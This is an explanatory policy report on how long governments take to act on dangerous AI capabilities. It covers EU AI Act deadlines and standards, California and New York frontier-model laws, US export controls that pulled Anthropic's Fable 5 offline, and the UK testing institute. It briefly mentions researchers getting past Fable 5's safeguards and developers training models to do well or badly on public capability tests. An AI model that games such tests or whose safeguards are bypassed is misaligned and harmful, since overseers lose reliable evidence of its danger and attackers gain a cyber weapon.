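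The buffer ends because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, even though the best models cost more to train each year. Toner writes that tasks that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. An attacker who wants to make a known virus needs only a model good enough for that task.

For hacking, the buffer seems to be shorter than that. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between leading models and those with openly available weights at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to Poireault's article on the Moody's report. The two weeks of repair and 107 days of installation above would fill about all of a four-month gap, leaving no time for flaws to wait in a queue, as most have.

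Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology. If the gap there is also four to seven months, even the covid vaccines, which took almost 11 months from genome to authorisation, would have come too late. The new DNA screening policy will take 340 days to come fully into effect. Work on these defences therefore has to begin before any model has the capability.

Good forecasts let governments act early, and Toner counts them as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer. She thought in 2025 that the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of it. A government that had acted then would have been about 18 months ahead of the November 2026 policy. The other way is to delay the spread of the capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Classifiers on those models also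 delay it somewhat.

### The case for restricting access

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to go further and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists permanently. In Toner's summary of their reasoning, AI could soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, some people would certainly try, and society can't reliably stop them. They argue that one success could kill millions, so if the defences aren't ready, the only remaining option is to keep the models from attackers. They propose to do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

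Biological defences are slow to put in place, which strengthens the argument for restriction. Telling a government to adapt within seven months is of little use if its vaccines will take eleven months and its mask stockpile three years. Restriction also doesn't require anyone to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose.

Toner accepts the argument up to its conclusion. She objects that the restrictions would have to get tighter every year as the capability got cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly have to expand from a few data centres to millions of home computers, and they would invade more people's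 privacy and stop fewer attackers as they did.

She admits that her approach could fail. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer. Her argument also covers only misuse. She still thinks export controls on chips make sense as a way to limit who can train the most advanced models, which need hundreds of thousands of chips.

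The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want only to delay open releases by a year or two, and she favours limited delays herself. An extra year would extend a buffer of four to seven months to 16 to 19 months. That is long enough to develop a vaccine at the 2020 pace or to phase in the DNA screening policy, but too short to fill an empty mask stockpile at 3M's 2020 rate.

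## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union gained the power to fine developers of the most capable AI models 63 months after it proposed its AI law. That is about ten times as long as open models now take to catch up with the best closed ones. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply are late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed part of the law, largely because of that delay.

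The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind many of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and let people oversee the system. The rules for general-purpose models matter more for dangerous capabilities, because they require the developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The EU mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems and kept the timetable for general-purpose models.

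### From proposal to enforcement

| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | – | 0 |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 32 |
| Signature of the final text | 13 June 2024 | 6 | 38 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 2 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 12 | 51 |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 | 63 |

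(These are whole months, so the gaps do not add up exactly.)

Negotiation took longest. Parliament and the national governments needed 32 months to agree on the substance, and the formal votes, legal checks and translations took another six.

The Act took 38 months from proposal to signature. It entered into force within another two months, on 1 August 2024, but companies did not have to do anything new on that date. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, 51 months after the proposal, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches for another year. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever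 is higher.

The best point to stop counting depends on whether companies comply before they can be fined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed in summer 2025 to follow a code of practice based on the Act, so the law probably influenced them a year before enforcement began. But a developer could have ignored the rules without a fine until August 2026. The 63-month figure, which runs to the start of enforcement, is therefore better for a safeguard that has to bind unwilling companies.

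The Act's coverage is still incomplete. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, although few of those models are still among the most capable. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and Data Protection Report (2026) notes that in practice these authorities can't start enforcing the rules until their governments have set them up.

The Commission has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

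### Why general-purpose models came late

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It classed a program that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. A model that can do both jobs, and thousands of others, did not fit this scheme well.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Within a week the national governments adopted a joint position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left the details to the Commission to settle later. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version of the law. In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly out of concern for young European companies such as Mistral. The negotiators settled on two tiers of duties. All developers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those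 whose models pose a *systemic risk* also have to test for severe dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

It is hard to say how much time general-purpose models added. The final talks ran from June to December 2023 and also had to settle other disputes, such as police use of facial recognition, so general-purpose models added less than six months to that stage. Parliament had already spent some time on them earlier in the year. They also created new work after the agreement, because someone had to write the code of practice and the Commission needed an office to supervise developers.

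These rules seem to have been put in place quickly because lawmakers added them late to a bill that was already well advanced. Developers had to follow them about 26 months after Parliament first wrote them down and 20 months after the political agreement. But it took 63 months to get from the original proposal to enforcement. A government that has no AI bill under way should plan for that longer period.

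### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, but it doesn't specify how companies should measure either. A *harmonised standard* supplies the technical detail. Companies don't have to use one, but those that do get a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to show that the company broke the law.

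The Commission starts the process with a formal request. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft the standards. They founded their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, before the request. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems, but they do not write the text.

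Once the committee has a draft, the national bodies collect comments on it in a stage called the *enquiry*. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. CEN and CENELEC can then publish the standard. It carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it matches the law and published a reference to it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette.

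### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timetable, *AI Act* (2025). That would have given companies 15 months to adapt before the main high-risk duties began in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too.

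In October 2025 the two organisations set a new target, the last quarter of 2026, and took what they called exceptional measures to meet it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of them. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The national bodies would skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry went well, and the committee would save any comments for the next version.

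By October 2026, one standard had completed the process. It covers *quality management*, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply. Luxembourg's standards body already listed it as published in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

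| Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, data quality, conformity assessment | Still in development in October 2026 |

### Drafting was the slow step

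The clearest evidence of delay is the logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its enquiry, when national bodies can comment on the draft, was due to start on 12 February 2025 but began more than 15 months later. The risk management draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026, a year after the original deadline for the finished standard.

The quality management standard followed the same pattern. CEN and CENELEC had not opened its enquiry by 23 October 2025, 29 months after the request. The later steps, including comments, publication and the Commission's check, took less than a year. Skipping votes could therefore save only a little time, while the small drafting group addressed the main delay, which came before the enquiry.

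According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, the standards are delayed because the subject is complex, the standards organisations are short of resources, and JTC 21 has to find agreement among an unusually large and varied membership. Some of the Act's requirements also have no equivalent in existing international work.

Europe would usually save time by adopting an international standard. One already existed for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission found that its aims and definitions did not match the Act, so it asked for a new standard. ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported that the committee also turned down an offer to write two other key standards jointly with the international bodies. Joint work might have produced standards that companies could use worldwide, but the committee would have had to agree the text with countries that don't have the AI Act.

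The Commission also contributed to the delay. It requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final law, so the experts began with a text that was still changing, and it updated the request only in June 2025. Waiting for the final text would not have been better, because companies' time to comply began to run as soon as the law came into force. The original deadline was also optimistic, since the Commission allowed 23 months for ten difficult subjects and European standards often take around three years.

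The first standard took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its appearance in the Official Journal. The Commission would have had to request even that one by March 2023 to have it in place by August 2026. Giving companies the planned 15 months to adapt as well would have meant requesting it by December 2021, two years before the law's requirements were known.

### The Digital Omnibus

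On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital laws. In the accompanying explanation, it cited the missing standards and delays in naming the national authorities and the bodies that certify products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final dates:

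| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The original dates reflected transition periods of two and three years, according to the JRC, the Commission's research centre. Under the new dates, the Act's main duties will apply to the listed uses more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to the regulated products more than seven years after it. The Omnibus also gave companies four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking output as AI-made if their AI generators were on the market before 2 August 2026.

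The Commission had proposed more flexible dates. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. The two dates now in law would have been only the latest possible start dates, but Parliament and the governments made them the actual ones. Companies now know when to be ready, but the duties will start on those dates whether the standards arrive early or are late again.

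The amendment passed quickly. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the governments on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the duties would have begun. The original Act took more than 39 months from proposal to entry into force. Lawmakers had much less to argue about this time because they had already settled the law's structure.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package. It sets detailed conditions for when a developer's safeguards are adequate, and lists refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards. A country with a general AI law can plausibly add a rule about a newly discovered danger in about a year if its politicians agree.

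### The arguments for and against the delay

In July 2025, well before the Omnibus, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself how much testing is enough, and learns only later whether a regulator agrees. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage that risk, but start-ups often can't. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations about the coming standards, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

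On 2 August 2026, the Official Journal listed no harmonised standards for the AI Act, and some countries had not set up the authorities the Act requires. A company that needed an outside body to certify its product might have had trouble finding one.

Opponents said the delay would harm the public. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. An applicant rejected by a biased program in 2027 will have less protection than under the original Act. Companies could also have obeyed the law without the standards, since they can keep logs and test for bias without a presumption of conformity.

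The new dates also exempt more products, because the duties apply to systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design. A company that sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements. The exemption matters less for software that changes every few months, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

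Some critics question who writes the standards. After questions to the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21, a complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A more open process would make the standards more legitimate, but it could also slow the writing of the standards, which is the step that has caused the delay.

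The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo objects for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she considers the high-risk rules excessive and the Omnibus mostly cosmetic. In her view, it only gives Brussels more time, and companies will face the same burden later.

Postponing the duties was defensible for products that need outside certification, but it is harder to defend for basic duties such as record keeping, which lawmakers could have left in place. The extra time may also be short. If the risk management and logging standards move from enquiry to the Official Journal as quickly as the first standard did, they will be published there by about May 2027. Companies would then have around six months to apply them before the first deadline, less than half of the 15 months in the original plan. They can start from the drafts, but the drafts may change. If more standards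 are late, companies will have the same reasons to ask for another delay in 2027.

### A code of practice in nine months

The standards now being written are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act provided for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is quicker to produce than a standard but weaker.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment. The group began on 30 September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before the duties applied.

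The transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose a systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework much like the company safety frameworks that already existed. It has to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model and adds safeguards where necessary. It sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model.

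The company must also protect the model's weights, at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers. That is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5, so the code does not require the slow projects needed to protect against the most capable states. After a serious incident, the company must send the authorities a first report. The deadline is two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

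Another commitment, explained in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a company to say who within it oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is effective. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this analysis 15 months after the code was finished because companies still needed help interpreting the commitment. The experts had left some of the details for later to save time.

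### What the code gave up for speed

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and they must find another way to demonstrate compliance for the parts of the code they did not sign.

Signing the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code can cite it as evidence, but the Commission doesn't have to disprove that the company complied, whereas it would have to if the company had followed a harmonised standard. The original Act let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act, but the Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need such approval.

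The experts who led the work on the code could also decide how to respond to comments. A standards committee has to build consensus, and the national bodies can vote its draft down. This helps explain why the code took nine months, while the quality management standard took at least 29 months to reach its enquiry stage. But companies and governments that dislike the code can say they never agreed to it.

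Part of the difference comes from the size of the task. The safety chapter applies to a small number of companies that build similar products, and several had already published frameworks the experts could borrow from. JTC 21 has to write rules that work for a surgical robot, a credit score and an exam marker. Nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for another code on frontier models, but not for standards that cover the whole economy.

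The code also relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter about this. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to enforce the Act and the code fully, first by asking questions, then by running its own evaluations and, if necessary, by imposing fines or removing a model from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, which would take technical staff as well as legal powers.

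Harmonised standards could eventually give these rules more weight, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for the first standard for high-risk systems, companies could rely on the new standard from about June 2030.

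## US state laws and federal emergency orders

California needed about 23 months to go from its first bill on the most capable AI models to a law in force. In June 2026, the US government took two such models off the market three days after their release. California first had to create the legal power to act, whereas the federal government relied on a statute Congress passed in 2018.

| Measure | Count starts | Ready or in force | Time |
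|---|---|---|---|
| California, both bills | 7 February 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 23 months |
| California, SB 53 alone | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Federal voluntary testing framework | 2 June 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |

### California's two bills

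State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

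To win over critics, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for these models, and both chambers had passed the bill by the end of August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

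Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was already under way and at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he used the academics' report to add duties for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

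SB 53 took just under 12 months to put in place counting from its introduction, less than six counting from the July amendments, and almost 28 counting from September 2023, when Wiener published an outline of the idea. The most useful figure for a planner is the 23 months from the first full bill, SB 1047, because SB 53 reused much of the work on that bill, including the threshold of 10^26 operations.

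If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect in January 2025, less than 11 months after its introduction, and the audits would have started a year later. California can therefore write such a law in about a year. The veto added a second year, which nobody could have predicted in February 2024.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047. It lacks the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and identity checks by cloud companies. It limits fines to $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a fine for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, or up to $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

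Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to them and protect unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

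Most affected companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, so three months between signature and enforcement was enough. California can now fine a company that ignores its framework, but the company still writes that framework and can release a dangerous model if the framework allows it.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought the text close to SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial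 regulator to oversee them. The June version would have taken effect 90 days after signature, but the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states dropped the rule that could have stopped a release. In June 2026, California could have fined Anthropic for breaking its published framework, but SB 53 gave the state no power to order Fable 5 offline.

### A letter instead of a law

The federal government had no AI law to use either. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. As Just Security points out, Trump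 could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing or new statute from Congress.

The framework was more than seven weeks from completion when the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department turned to export law instead. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad.

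A US agency normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments before making a new rule. The bureau can skip this process by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

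Export rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The letter to Anthropic therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees.

The three days between launch and withdrawal are an activation time. Congress had completed the slower step of creating the legal power eight years earlier, so officials only had to decide to use it and write a letter. They could also lift the controls without a vote, and did so on 30 June.

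### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department could use the law quickly partly because nobody had to settle first whether it applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including Russia and China. However, it blocked every foreign national, and it did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

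The larger difficulty is that customers abroad receive only text from Anthropic, while the model's weights and source code stay on the company's servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

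The government could reply that access to a model might amount to handing over some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

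Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools. But the letter targeted the models as a whole. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but it would have left ordinary users unaffected and locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguard.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually take longer than a week, so officials can impose and withdraw an emergency order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

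### From an order to a request

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public because the government had asked it to, this time without a letter. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". A competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. The administration approved a wider launch 12 days after the limited release.

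That day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had become an involuntary approval system. By October the framework was still not public, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, described a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

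Conner had argued at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, although no single step amounted to licensing, the government now influenced the standards new models had to meet, who got them early and when the public could have them. Companies also knew what might happen if they refused. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the lack of rules. With no duty to explain its choices, an administration could give early access to one political party and not the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

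"Licensing" fairly describes how the two June releases worked, though it may overstate how regular the system is. A licence applicant can read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, whereas OpenAI received a government request and there was no published test for it to pass.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework roughly on time. The order's 60-day deadline fell on Saturday 1 August, and officials went through the completed text with companies on Tuesday 4 August. They told the companies they would not publish it. The text is not classified, but an official quoted by The Next Web said this was no reason to "broadcast" it.

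The public knows about the framework mostly from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The framework leaves out models with openly available weights, although The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that this might change.

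Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the participating companies had commented on a draft but were essentially relying on memory for the final version. Companies that were not invited knew even less, and Semafor found concern in the industry that they would stay away because they couldn't tell what they would be joining.

The order directs the agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to cover. Keeping the test secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a public one, and foreign states could see which attacks worry the US most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of AI regulation, accepts that the test might need to be classified but sees "no good reason to hide how the program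 works." The government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal without revealing the test.

The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies to get more information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The group argues that the public has "almost no details" about how the framework works, which companies take part, how officials choose them or what legal authority the reviews have.

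The government also lacked people to test models. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, blamed officials who had dismissed the risks. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" and called the result "almost vibes-based". In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models at scale before release. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined Fable 5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the repair. The department had apparently forced the model offline before CAISI finished judging the safeguards.

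A government can use an existing power within days, but creating a new one takes much longer. Using a power well also requires criteria, testers and a legal basis that will hold up in court. The June order produced none of these in time for Fable 5.

### The security case and its critics

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defended the export controls as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. If officials believed this, they could not wait for a framework due in August, because a customer can misuse a model the day it goes on sale and the government cannot undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid afterward.

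The argument for the order is weakest on the evidence of danger. As described in the earlier section on cyber safeguards, weaker models could find the same flaws, and dozens of independent experts opposed the order. The argument for having an emergency power is much stronger than for how the government used it that week. Days earlier, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

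Some of the fiercest criticism came from people who generally oppose AI regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that secret testing violates the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. Even people who want little regulation have a reason to prefer a written law to an unwritten policy, because companies would at least know what they had to do.

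Another objection is that denying foreigners access may not work. According to an analysis in Lawfare, export controls on a strong hacking model could be justifiable, but the controls on chips are a warning. After three years of tighter limits, Chinese models had moved closer to the American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. These figures show that users cut off from an American model have alternatives, but they do not prove that the controls backfired, because customers choose models for many reasons, including price.

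Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that an unpredictable emergency power could discourage companies from sharing information with the government. If a developer finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model and expects a sudden ban in response, its executives may keep quiet. The government would then lose time it needs to prepare vaccines and other defences, which take much longer to put in place than an emergency order sent by letter.

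In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the security agencies' power to grow anyway. Once they see every model four weeks early, they can delay a release without forbidding it, by taking longer over a test or waiting a few days to return a call. Leicht proposes dividing the work among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators before this becomes routine.

### Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

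Congress could fix the legal basis with a statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one for the most capable models. Members have introduced several bills. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give independent evaluators a formal role. Conner lists an AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

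A federal law might also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years. If Congress passed that draft unchanged, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose much of their force soon after taking effect.

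In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress, and Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. On 4 December, Democrats were still setting out their plans, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

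Leicht wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon, even if its quality suffers. The alternative may be a law written during a crisis, like the PATRIOT Act, which gave the executive more power after the attacks of September 2001. A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53, or in December 2028 if it took as long as California's two bills together.

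## Government institutes that test AI models

A government that can order a model offline still needs people who can judge whether the model is dangerous. Britain opened a testing institute about six months after announcing the money for it. The institute took another year to publish results from a pre-release test of a model, and up to three years to build a technical staff of 100. In late 2026 it still had no legal right to access a model without the company's consent.

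### The British institute's first three years

According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce to help Britain build advanced AI and make it safe. In June, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair and reported directly to the prime minister. Ministers modelled it on the country's Vaccine Taskforce and gave it similar freedom to make its own decisions, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

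When Hogarth arrived, the technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of this experience between them. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October. Days later, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

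| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First £100 million | April 2023 | 0 |
| First research director, advisory board and promises of access to models | September 2023 | 4 |
| Institute opens | November 2023 | 6 |
| Tests before release under way | February 2024 | 9 |
| First published results, on models already in public use | May 2024 | 13 |
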